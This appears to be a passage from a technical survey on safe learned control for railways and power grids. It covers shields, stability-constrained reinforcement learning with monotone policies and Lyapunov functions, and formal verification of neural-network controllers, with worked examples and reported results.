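Railway engineers have used formal methods for decades, which makes trains a natural place to try a shield. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) studied a train that drives itself through a shunting yard and reads the signals with a camera. The learned part is an image-recognition network rather than a control policy. They modelled the yard and the steering system in the B method, a formal language long used in railway signalling, and ran the model in ProB, a tool that executes and checks such models. The steering system is meant to be safe if the camera system makes no mistakes.

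The network that detects railway signals in images made many mistakes, so two protections were added, a shield and certified control. The shield compares the network's detections with a map of the signals. It ignores any detected signal that is not on the map, and stops the train if the network does not detect a signal that the map shows. Certified control is a separate checker that looks for expected features, such as contours, in the part of the image where the network detected a signal. It rejects the detection if it cannot confirm the signal.

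They ran 500 simulations of each arrangement. A run counts as unsafe if it reaches a situation in which an accident might happen.

| Arrangement | Safe runs | Distance travelled (model units) | Correct detections used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | 100% | 6.4 | – |
| Certified control alone | 63.2% | 221.2 | 2,335 |
| Shield alone | 82.8% | 247.8 | 9,155 |
| Shield and certified control | 63.0% | 216.8 | 2,094 |
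| Shield and certified control, stop signals exempt from the check | 80.4% | 247.0 | 8,929 |

In every run without protection, the network soon detected a stop signal that did not exist and the train stopped, so it hardly moved and was perfectly safe. Both protections removed these false alarms, which let the train travel far enough to encounter real hazards.

Adding certified control to the shield reduced the share of safe runs by almost 20 percentage points. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to the checker rejecting correct detections. In the dangerous runs, the network first correctly reported a signal that allowed the train to proceed, and the signal then changed back to stop. If the checker rejected the new detection, the train kept acting on the old permission. The shield did not intervene because it stops the train only when no signal has been reported at a known position, and the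 network had already reported one there. The last row of the table supports this explanation. When the checker no longer applied to stop signals, the result was close to that of the shield alone, and with 500 runs the remaining difference could be chance.

The checker was good at removing false detections, but a false stop signal only causes a delay, while a missed one can cause a collision. The system should therefore have treated a rejected stop signal as a reason to stop. Combining protections is safe only if engineers verify them together, including what each one does when the other makes an error.

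The percentages are useful for comparing the arrangements, but not for estimating accident rates on a real railway. The images came from videos of the track, and in each simulation step there was a 25% chance that a signal or another part of the yard would change, which is probably far more often than in practice. Even so, about one run in six was unsafe under the best arrangement that let the train make progress. Gruteser and colleagues attribute the remaining danger to their network's quality and the signals it missed, and conclude that a map of signal positions is not enough to make up for these problems.

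## Restricting the policy so that stability follows from its structure

A safety filter has to find an acceptable action in every control cycle, however bad the policy is. Building the guarantee into the policy's structure avoids this work at runtime. Engineers prove once that every policy in some class has the property they need, and the learning algorithm searches only that class. In power systems, researchers have mostly used this approach to prove stability, which is a different property from staying within limits.

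### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A plant is stable around an operating point if small disturbances cause only small deviations and the plant then returns to that point. An unstable controller can turn a small disturbance into a growing oscillation, for example by correcting too strongly each time.

The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, the energy-like certificate from the section on safe sets. If $e_t$ is the deviation from the operating point at step $t$, the function $V$ must satisfy

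$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(e) > 0 \text{ for } e \ne 0, \qquad V(e_{t+1}) < V(e_t) \text{ for } e_t \ne 0.$$

If $V$ and the plant's equations are continuous and $V$ grows without limit as the deviation grows, the plant returns from any starting deviation, and showing this does not require calculating the trajectories.

Finding $V$ is the hard part. Many methods train a second neural network alongside the policy to represent it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists two open problems for Lyapunov methods: whether such a certificate is still valid when a network only approximates it, and whether it holds under conditions unlike those in training. The voltage and frequency studies below avoid the first problem by deriving $V$ by hand from the physics of the grid.

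### The voltage at one bus

Solar panels raise the voltage on a distribution line at midday, and heavy demand lowers it in the evening. The inverter that connects the panels to the grid can counteract both by changing its reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

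Let $e$ be the voltage deviation as a fraction of nominal, and let $X$ be the change in voltage per unit of reactive power. At each step the policy reads $e$ and reduces the injection by $f(e)$, so

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - X f(e_t).$$

Suppose $f(0) = 0$, $f$ rises with $e$, and its slope is always below $2/X$. The correction $X f(e)$ then always pushes the voltage towards nominal by less than twice the deviation, so the next deviation is smaller than the present one. This makes $V(e) = e^2$ a Lyapunov function.

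With $X = 0.5$, the bound on the slope is 4. The policy $f(e) = 3e$ multiplies the deviation by $1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$ at each step, so a voltage that starts 8% too high has deviations of 0.08, −0.04, 0.02 and so on towards zero. A policy with a slope of 5 also corrects in the right direction, but by too much. The factor is −1.5, so the deviations grow in size, from 0.08 to −0.12 to 0.18.

The policy can be a curve that responds weakly to small deviations and strongly to large ones, and learning determines its shape. A tighter restriction on the slope also limits how long a deviation takes to shrink. If every slope lies between 1 and 3, the deviation at least halves at each step, so 0.08 falls to 0.01 or less within three steps. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition of this kind for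 whole networks.

### Building the restriction into the network

An ordinary neural network can have any slope, and adding a penalty for wrong slopes would only be a soft constraint. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, construct a network that can only rise. For positive deviations its output is

$$f^+(e) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \max(e - b_j,\, 0), \qquad 0 = b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_m.$$

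Each term is zero until the deviation passes $b_j$ and linear after that, so the curve consists of straight pieces. Piece $l$ has slope $s_l = w_1 + \dots + w_l$. Cui and colleagues train non-negative slopes instead of the weights, then compute the weights as $w_1 = s_1$ and $w_l = s_l - s_{l-1}$. A mirrored copy covers negative deviations.

The designer can build in the upper limit the same way, for example by setting $s_l = s_{\max}/(1 + \exp(-\theta_l))$, with $s_{\max}$ just below $2/X$, and letting the algorithm adjust $\theta_l$. Any value of $\theta_l$ then gives a permitted slope, so no training step can move the policy outside the class.

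Suppose $X = 0.5$ and the slopes are 0 up to a deviation of 0.02, 1 from there to 0.05, and 3 beyond. At a deviation of 0.08 the output is $0.03 \times 1 + 0.03 \times 3 = 0.12$, and the next deviation is $0.08 - 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.02$. The policy then stops acting, because deviations up to 0.02 fall in its deadband, the range it ignores.

Cui and colleagues also prove that, with enough terms, this network can approximate as closely as desired any continuous, increasing function that passes through zero and has bounded slope. The construction therefore excludes no useful policy of that kind, but it does exclude policies that are not increasing or that use other inputs.

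### Several buses on one line

Reactive power at one bus also changes the voltage at its neighbours. In the usual linear model, $v = Xq + v^{\mathrm{env}}$, where $v$ lists the bus voltages, $q$ lists the reactive power injections and $v^{\mathrm{env}}$ is the part of the voltages set by loads and solar output. $X$ is now a matrix, and its entry for two buses grows with the reactance of the lines that their paths to the substation share.

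Controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. Take two buses with

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and give both inverters a slope of 3, which was safe for a single bus. If both voltages are 8% high, each inverter corrects its own bus and also most of its neighbour's deviation. The next deviation is $0.08 - 0.9 \times 3 \times 0.08 = -0.136$ at both buses, and the one after that is 0.231.

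The proof for one bus extends with $V(e) = e^\top X^{-1} e$. Writing $f$ for the list of corrections, the change in $V$ over one step is

$$-2 f^\top e + f^\top X f.$$

If no slope exceeds $s$, the first term is at most $-(2/s)\,f^\top f$. The second is at most $\lambda_{\max}(X)\, f^\top f$, where $\lambda_{\max}(X)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$. So $V$ decreases whenever $s < 2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9, so the limit on $s$ is about 2.2. With ten buses coupled as strongly as these two, the limit would be about 0.49, so each controller's slope has to be much smaller as the number of controllers grows.

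A single limit for all buses is stricter than necessary. Feng, Shi and colleagues use a policy that sets the rate at which reactive power changes, and require the diagonal matrix of its slopes to lie between zero and $(2/\Delta T)X^{-1}$, where $\Delta T$ is the time between control steps. For $\Delta T = 1$, one of the two inverters may have a slope of 3 if the other stays below about 1.37. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) optimises the individual limits before training. In its tests, the optimised limits lowered the average cost by about 5% compared with the uniform limit and by about 18% compared with the best linear controller.

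Communication between buses relaxes the monotonicity condition further. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), the controllers can coordinate, and only their collective response has to be monotone. Without communication, each controller has to be monotone on its own.

As $\Delta T$ approaches zero, the upper limit disappears and only the requirement to rise remains. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) proved this version first, in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*. It needs no values for the line parameters, since $X$ is positive definite, as required, in any tree-shaped network whose lines all have positive reactance. Feng, Shi and colleagues also describe their constraint as independent of the model, but with a finite time step this is only partly true, because engineers need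 an upper bound on $X$ to choose the slopes. The slope of 5 in the one-bus example shows what can happen without one.

### What the voltage studies measured

Both papers put the monotone network into DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and compare it with ordinary DDPG and a linear policy. Each inverter measures only its own voltage. In each test, the researchers ran 500 scenarios in which voltages started outside the permitted range of ±5% of nominal, and stopped each run after 100 steps. The table gives the average number of steps until the voltages recovered.

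| Test network | Linear policy | Monotone policy | Ordinary DDPG, successful runs only | Runs in which ordinary DDPG failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 buses, one phase | 48.4 | 32.0 | – | 30–40% |
| 123 buses, one phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 | 63% |
| 13 buses, three phases | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three phases | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 57% |

The monotone policy restored the voltages in every run and used 23% to 36% less reactive power than the linear policy. Shi and colleagues gave ordinary DDPG a larger neural network and three times as many training episodes on the 56-bus network, so its failures are not obviously due to too small a neural network or too little training.

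When ordinary DDPG succeeded on the three-phase networks, it recovered two to three times faster than the monotone policy. Feng, Shi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between stability and the flexibility of the neural network. The comparison is not quite fair, because the runs in which DDPG succeeded may have been the easier ones, while the monotone policy's average includes all 500. The restriction probably slows recovery by less than the table suggests, but these figures cannot show how much less.

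The papers claim that the guarantee also holds during training, but it holds only for the policy itself, not for the random noise that DDPG adds to each action to explore. This noise continually disturbs the system, so the voltage hovers around the permitted range instead of settling in it.

The guarantee also does not cover buses without a controller. In the main test on the 56-bus network, only five buses had one. Because of this limit, Feng, Shi and colleagues put a controller at every bus of the 13-bus network except the substation, and they list uncontrolled buses among the problems still to solve. According to UCSD's project page *Stability-constrained Learning*, the group has also run a 13-bus case on a real-time simulator at the university's testbed, but the network was still simulated.

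### Frequency control

Primary frequency control is the automatic response in the first seconds after generation and demand stop matching. Most generators use droop control, which changes the power in proportion to the frequency deviation. Inverters can follow almost any curve, so Cui and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a better one. They model each bus by the swing equation,

$$M_i \dot\omega_i = p_i - D_i\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

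where $\omega_i$ is the frequency deviation, $\theta_i$ the voltage angle, $M_i$ the inertia, $p_i$ the net power fed in, $D_i$ the natural damping and $B_{ij}$ the strength of the line to bus $j$. The policy $u_i$ is the amount by which the inverter reduces its output.

The Lyapunov function is close to a physical energy. It adds the kinetic energy of the generators, measured relative to the final frequency, to the energy stored in the angle differences, plus a small correction term. If $u_i$ rises with $\omega_i$, the inverter acts like extra friction and always removes this energy. The condition therefore does not depend on the grid's parameters. It also sets no upper limit on the slope, because the proof treats time as continuous.

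Cui and colleagues state that the grid recovers from any state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, whatever their frequencies. This claim is too broad. Two generators that start within 90 degrees of each other but at very different speeds can swing past that limit, like a pendulum pushed hard enough to go over the top, and the proof no longer applies there. The result is safe to use only for starting states from which the angles provably stay within the limit.

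They tested the method on the IEEE 39-bus system with ten generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. Averaged over random starting states, a combined measure of the largest frequency deviation and control effort was about 11% lower than with optimised droop control. After a sudden load increase, the largest frequency deviation was similar to that under droop control, but the inverters used much less control effort.

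An unrestricted network trained in the same way produced large, unstable oscillations in the simulation, even though its training loss had settled at a finite value and the learning curve showed no sign of a problem. Cui and colleagues point out that training covers only a finite number of trajectories. Theirs were also only two seconds long, which may have been too short for a slow oscillation to add much to the loss.

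Cui and colleagues train by differentiating through the swing equations, so the algorithm needs a model of the grid even though the stability proof does not depend on its parameters. Training took about 18 minutes, compared with about 70 for a general-purpose algorithm, and the resulting policy was about 5% cheaper.

Primary control normally stops the frequency from drifting but leaves it away from nominal. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the same monotone networks to an integral controller, which responds to the accumulated error instead of the present one. According to Cui and colleagues, an earlier design by Zhang and Cortés (2019) for distributed control of frequency transients used a Lyapunov function as a constraint, and the controllers were tuned by hand rather than learned.

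### A microgrid controller trained by imitation

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. Its network controls wind turbines, which can release energy from their spinning rotors when the frequency drops. Given the size of each disturbance, an optimiser calculates offline the actions that keep the frequency above its limit with the least effort. The network then learns to reproduce these actions from four measurements, without the disturbance as an input.

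Kamal and colleagues train a policy with several inputs, so a rising curve is no longer enough to guarantee stability. They use a linear model of the microgrid with four state variables and look for a function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ that falls at every step. They assume only that each neuron's output stays between two straight lines through zero, which turns the stability condition into a matrix inequality in $P$ and the network's weights. Training alternates between matching the optimiser's actions and satisfying the inequality.

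This proof applies only to the weights at the end of training, whereas a monotone network is stable for every setting of its weights. The alternating method stops when the two halves of the problem agree to within a tolerance, so engineers should check the inequality again with the final weights. The inequality does not include the deadband that Kamal and colleagues later add to the network's output.

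They tested the controller in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. A sudden imbalance of 0.75 megawatts lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about the limit of 59.5 Hz with it. The results for 0.65 and 0.70 megawatts were similar. The controller stays so close to the limit because the optimiser it imitates minimises effort.

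The title refers to guaranteed performance, but the proof covers only stability. The network learns the frequency limit from examples, and in tests on the four-variable model some trajectories slightly violated it. Kamal and colleagues reply that protection relays act after a delay and that designers can set a stricter limit during training. Both are reasonable precautions, but neither proves that the frequency will stay within the limit.

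Another of their tests shows the opposite failure, in which a linear policy trained without a stability constraint kept the frequency above the limit during the first dip but then oscillated more and more widely. Stability therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller will respect a limit, nor does respecting the limit at first show that it is stable.

### When the linear model is wrong

The voltage proofs leave out power losses in the lines, which makes voltage depend linearly on reactive power. On a real line, voltage becomes more sensitive to changes in load as the load grows. The direct-current circuit from the section on plant models shows the same effect. When its voltage has fallen to about 0.86, a further change in load moves the voltage 40% more than it would under a light load.

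If $X$ in the one-bus example rises by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, the slope limit falls from 4 to about 2.9. The policy with a slope of 3 then gives successive deviations of 0.08, −0.088 and 0.097, so it becomes unstable when the line is under stress. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the limit from the largest $X$ that a conformant model allows, but the policy then responds more slowly in normal conditions. The simulators in the voltage studies solve the full power-flow equations, so the studies' good results suggest that the linear model was adequate for those networks, but they do not bound its error.

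The proofs also assume that the inverters never run out of reactive power. If an inverter can change its injection by at most 0.1 and $X$ is 0.5, it can correct a deviation of at most 0.05. A voltage 12% too high then stays outside the permitted range under any policy.

### What the restriction excludes

A monotone policy whose only input is its current local voltage cannot use a solar forecast, take its earlier actions into account, or act less when a neighbouring controller is better placed to respond. Some policies that do these things would be stable and cheaper to operate. The proof does not cover them because its condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. This restriction is a form of conservatism, and a later section describes how to measure the resulting loss in performance.

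### Stable controllers can still break limits

Stability concerns the return to normal after a disturbance, and the voltage proofs assume that loads and solar output stay constant during that return. Suppose a bank of clouds lowers the voltage by 0.02 at every step, and the policy has a slope of 0.5 with $X = 0.5$. The deviation settles at −0.08, where the policy's correction offsets the 0.02 drop at each step. Although the policy satisfies the stability condition, the voltage stays below its lower limit while the disturbance continues.

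One controller can also push a neighbour out of range. In the two-bus example, the condition permits both policies to ignore deviations of up to 5% and have a slope of 2 beyond that. With these policies, if the first bus is 12% above nominal and the second is 3% below, the first inverter lowers its own voltage to 5% above nominal in one step, but also lowers the second bus to 8.6% below. Both voltages eventually return to the permitted range, but a protection relay may act before they do.

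Frequency has the same problem. If a grid loses 150 megawatts and its generators and inverters together respond with 250 megawatts per hertz, the frequency settles 0.6 Hz below nominal. The grid is stable at that frequency, but the deviation exceeds a limit of 0.5 Hz.

Engineers who need both properties can add a filter based on barrier functions. But the filter changes the policy's actions, and the combined controller may no longer be monotone, in which case they need a new stability proof that includes the filter. In some states, the action the barrier function requires may also violate the Lyapunov condition. According to Kushwaha and Biron, satisfying both conditions at once with an uncertain model is an open problem.

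## Verifying the trained network

Engineers can train an ordinary network instead of restricting the policy's structure, and then try to prove that the network respects the limit. The proof has to cover every input in a stated region, such as every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

A verifier takes the trained network's weights, the input region and a condition on the output. It either proves the condition, returns a counterexample (an input that breaks it), or stops without an answer. For a policy that takes the highest-scoring action, the condition can compare scores. For example, whenever one of two parallel lines is loaded above 90%, the score for opening the other line must be lower than the highest score among the other actions.

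### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1, and the output

$$f(x,y) = \max(0,\,x+y) + \max(0,\,x-y).$$

Each of the two terms is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common type of neuron, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the output must never exceed 3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of values through the network layer by layer. Both $x+y$ and $x-y$ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and $f$ is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the limit, although the true maximum is only 2. It is loose because the method bounds each neuron separately, and the two neurons cannot both output 2 for the same input. The first outputs 2 only if $y = 1$, and the second only if $y = -1$.

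Branch and bound divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. If $y$ is between 0 and 1, then $x+y$ is at most 2 and $x-y$ is at most 1, so $f$ is at most 3. By symmetry, the same bound holds when $y$ is between −1 and 0, so the two cases together prove the limit. Cutting the range of $y$ into strips of width $h$, with a cut at zero, gives a bound of $2+h$, so getting within 0.01 of the true maximum takes 200 strips. With dozens of inputs, the number of pieces can quickly become unmanageable.

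A better bound keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For $z$ between −2 and 2, the straight line $z/2 + 1$ never lies below $\max(0,z)$. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

$$f(x,y) \le \frac{x+y}{2} + 1 + \frac{x-y}{2} + 1 = x + 2 \le 3.$$

The $y$ terms cancel, and the proof succeeds without any splitting. CROWN, a widely used method, computes linear bounds of this kind for networks with many layers. Its successor α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines and adds branch and bound, which can split the problem by input range or by whether a neuron is on or off.

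An exact method describes each neuron with a binary variable $b$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with input $z$ between −2 and 2, the output $o$ must satisfy

$$o \ge 0, \qquad o \ge z, \qquad o \le 2b, \qquad o \le z + 2(1-b).$$

With $b = 1$ these inequalities force $o = z$, and with $b = 0$ they force $o = 0$. Maximising the network's output under such constraints is a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose solvers can handle. The small network's two neurons have four on/off combinations. The output is $2x$ if both are on, $x+y$ or $x-y$ if only one is on, and 0 if both are off. None of these exceeds 2, so the solver finds the true maximum of 2.

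A network with 1,000 neurons has $2^{1000}$ on/off combinations. Solvers can skip most of them, because bounds show that many neurons are always on or always off in the given region. But Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard and that the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. An exact method, or one that branches for as long as necessary, will always reach an answer in principle, but in practice the verifier has a time limit and may stop before reaching one.

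### Certified violations in power-flow networks

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that supply all loads within the grid's limits. Operators solve it repeatedly, and researchers have trained neural networks to predict the solution much faster. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) traces several years of work on verifying neural networks for power systems, from those that classify operating points as stable or unstable to those that predict optimal power flow. For the latter, researchers computed the largest possible constraint violation. With the full alternating-current equations, this took up to five hours even for small grids.

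Chevalier and colleagues made the calculation faster for a simplified linear grid model with 300 buses. Their network had 1,000 ReLU neurons, and each load could vary by up to 25% from nominal. They added layers that output the smallest remaining margin across the 68 generator limits, so one proof about the extended network covers all the limits instead of checking them one by one. A small ReLU network can compute this minimum because $\min(p,q) = p - \max(0,\,p-q)$.

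α,β-CROWN found a violation at the generators' actual (nominal) limits in about 6 seconds, so the network was unsafe at those limits. It also found a violation with limits 10% above nominal. With limits 20% above nominal, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation exists, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had not finished after an hour.

Proofs that include the N−1 rule were much less advanced. Chevalier and colleagues tested them on a four-bus grid and a four-neuron network. They trained the network on loads of up to 2 per unit but verified it only for loads up to 0.1. Gurobi proved all six test cases. A faster calculation, which used their extension of α,β-CROWN without branching, proved only two.

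*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses the full alternating-current equations and grids with up to 793 buses. The main network predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give the currents and powers. The paper also tests a network that predicts only the generators' power and voltage set-points. An iterative solver must then calculate the rest of the grid's state. The verifier cannot carry bounds through that solver, so for this design it can certify only the generators' power and voltage.

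Their main contribution is to use the verifier during training. After the first 50 of 1,000 training passes, they add a penalty based on CROWN's upper bounds on the worst violations anywhere in the input region (loads from 60% to 100% of nominal). These bounds are differentiable, so the learning algorithm can adjust the weights to lower them. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the smallest violation bound it can prove within 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid.

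The table gives the certified bounds for the networks that predict bus voltages. "Before" means ordinary training and "after" means training with the penalty. Voltage and power are in per unit, so a voltage violation of 0.10 is 10% of the nominal voltage. The line-flow figures compare squared currents.

| Grid | Voltage, before | Voltage, after | Line flow, before | Line flow, after | Generator active power, before | Generator active power, after |
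|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 10.96 | 0.00 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 8.25 | 0.61 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 5.28 | 0.71 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 38.33 | 2.12 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The figures are upper bounds, so the true violations may be much smaller. A voltage that exceeds its limit by 53 times the nominal value is physically meaningless and shows only that the verifier's bounds were extremely loose when its time ran out. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the new networks being easier to verify rather than safer.

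The results on test data are similar. Giraud and colleagues also recorded the largest violation in 5,000 test cases for each of four kinds of limits on each of the four grids. Training with the penalty made the largest violation worse in nine of these 16 comparisons and better in five. They conclude that the network has learned to predict feasible grid states more precisely, but these results do not support that.

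In the table, only the bound for line flow on the 57-bus grid reached zero. On the 793-bus grid, the certified voltage violation of 0.35 is seven times the 5% deviation allowed in the earlier grid examples. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this violation may have to fall further before operators can use the trained network. They argue that voltages and line flows need stronger guarantees than generator set-points, because operators can clamp set-points to their limits but do not set voltages or line flows directly.

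The predicted voltages also don't exactly match the real grid, because the load they imply at each bus may differ from the actual load. On the 793-bus grid, agreement at individual buses averaged 85% for active power and 72% for reactive power after training with the penalty, down from 90% and 82%. If the generators followed the network's set-points, the grid would settle at somewhat different voltages, which the proof does not cover.

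These networks learned to imitate an optimiser's solutions through supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The verification method still applies to a reinforcement learning policy because it uses only the trained weights. But a policy's actions change its later inputs, whereas a power-flow network makes a single prediction from loads it does not influence.

### How errors grow in a closed loop

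A closed-loop proof has to enclose all the states that the network and the plant can reach together, and these enclosures can grow even when the plant itself settles. In the one-bus voltage example with $X = 0.5$, a policy with a slope of 1 halves the deviation at each step:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.5\,e_t.$$

Suppose the deviation starts between −0.08 and 0.08. A verifier that analyses the network separately finds that the correction lies between −0.04 and 0.04. If it then pairs every deviation with every correction, the next deviation could be anywhere between −0.12 and 0.12. This range grows by half at each step and reaches ±0.61 after five steps, while the true deviation has shrunk to 0.0025 or less. The verifier has included cases that never happen, such as the policy raising a voltage that is already too high.

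*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) measured this effect on a double integrator, a plant with only a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with ten hidden neurons. The error in the table is the area of the computed enclosure divided by the area of a box around simulated states, minus 1, so a perfect enclosure has an error near zero. Semidefinite programming is a type of optimisation that is slower than linear programming but gives tighter bounds.

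| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network and plant analysed separately, linear bounds | 0.02 s | 654,556 |
| Analysed together, linear programming | 0.02 s | 1,590 |
| Analysed together, semidefinite programming | 43 s | 207 |
| Linear programming, starting region split into 16 | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming, starting region split into 16 | 670 s | 12 |

Analysing the network and the plant together removes most of the error, and splitting the starting region removes much of what remains. Splitting takes little computation here because the plant has only two state variables, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Everett therefore recommends splitting mainly when the network has few inputs or only a few of them are uncertain.

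### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft approaches, the system advises whether to turn and how sharply. For the early design, engineers computed a policy by dynamic programming, which solves a Markov decision process when its model is known, and stored the policy in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

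Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to test Reluplex, one of the first exact verifiers for ReLU networks. One property they proved is that the networks never advise that there is no conflict in a specified range of situations where an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. But each property covers only a single decision, so an aircraft could still collide if, for example, the advice alternated between left and right.

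Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They searched backwards from collision states for encounters that lead to them when the aircraft follows the networks' advice. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system, but still found encounters that end in a collision and confirmed them with the original networks. The result applies to the networks made from an early prototype, not to later versions of ACAS Xu.

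Engineers can use a safe set to prove closed-loop safety without tracking the plant over time. If they have already computed such a set, they only have to show that, from every state in it, the network's next action keeps the plant inside. The same proof applies at every later step, so enclosure errors don't accumulate. For the train, the verifier would have to show that the network never accelerates when the distance to the stopping point is below the required value.

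That condition contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) developed a verifier for such conditions and linked its results to proofs about the plant's motion. They applied it to networks for a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They proved safety with no time limit in some scenarios and mapped the regions where the networks are unsafe in others.

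Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, instead train a policy so that a verifier can prove its safety for a fixed number of steps. They start with a short horizon and gradually lengthen it, focusing on starting states from which the system breaks a limit or comes close to it. If one policy cannot cover every starting state, they keep it for the states where the proof succeeds and train another for the rest.

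On five simulated driving and drone tasks, Wu and colleagues verified safety over horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. Beyond those horizons, the policies stayed safe for the rest of each episode in simulation, but this was not proved. The proofs assume that a ReLU network models the plant exactly, so they do not cover errors in that model.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

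The main comparison of tools for verifying single networks is the annual VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks, nine of them in an extended track, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers run every tool themselves on standard hardware and compare speed and scalability, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Chevalier and colleagues reported in 2023 that the leading verifiers could handle networks with tens of thousands of neurons. Many control policies need fewer, but the difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and the condition to be proved.

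ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for plants with neural-network controllers. The plants have far fewer state variables than a power grid. The largest in the 2023 edition, a quadrotor and an aeroplane, had 12 each.

Marzari and colleagues find the same imbalance in their July 2026 survey. Only three of the methods in their main comparison cover more than one step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. They call the lack of standard multi-step benchmarks for learned policies an open problem. Their own runtime comparison covers single decisions with noisy sensors, on ACAS Xu and small control tasks such as balancing a pole. Many tools perform about equally well on ACAS Xu, but on the other tasks, methods based on bound propagation outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows.

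Policies with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one decision to the next, and only some internal states can arise in real operation. A verifier that includes the others may report counterexamples that could never happen. Infrastructure controllers may need memory, for instance to infer wear in a pump when they cannot observe it directly. Marzari and colleagues also list transformers and groups of cooperating policies as unsolved cases.

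### Filtering only where the proof fails

A failed proof can still be useful if it shows where the policy is unsafe. Several tools now map the whole unsafe region instead of stopping at the first counterexample. For a network that advises aircraft to climb or descend, Marzari and colleagues report that computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method, RF-ProVe, covered about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

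*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a map of safe and unsafe inputs to decide when a safety filter has to run. A fast sampling method first divides the input space into pieces that look safe and pieces that do not. An exact verifier, Marabou, then checks every piece that looks safe and reclassifies it as unsafe if it finds a counterexample. In operation, the policy acts alone in the pieces proven safe, and the filter checks its actions everywhere else. A clustering step merges the unsafe pieces, about 60,000 on average, so that the controller can quickly check whether the current input is in an unsafe region. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which only makes the filter run more often than necessary.

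One study trained more than 250 policies for a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The five best had no collisions in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In further runs without a filter, the same policies had collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6%. A policy that has a collision in 0.3% of its runs has a 74% chance of completing 100 runs without one, so the lack of collisions in the first trials was not surprising.

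A filter that checked every action stopped the collisions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute. The filter changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. With verification-guided shielding, the filter ran 29% to 45% of the time, which reduced the slowdown to a factor of 13 to 22. Exact verification took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster.

Corsi and colleagues report a larger saving for some policies on a robot navigation task, where the filter ran as little as 1.3% of the time. But they skipped exact verification on that task to save time, so those results have only the sampling method's probabilistic guarantee.

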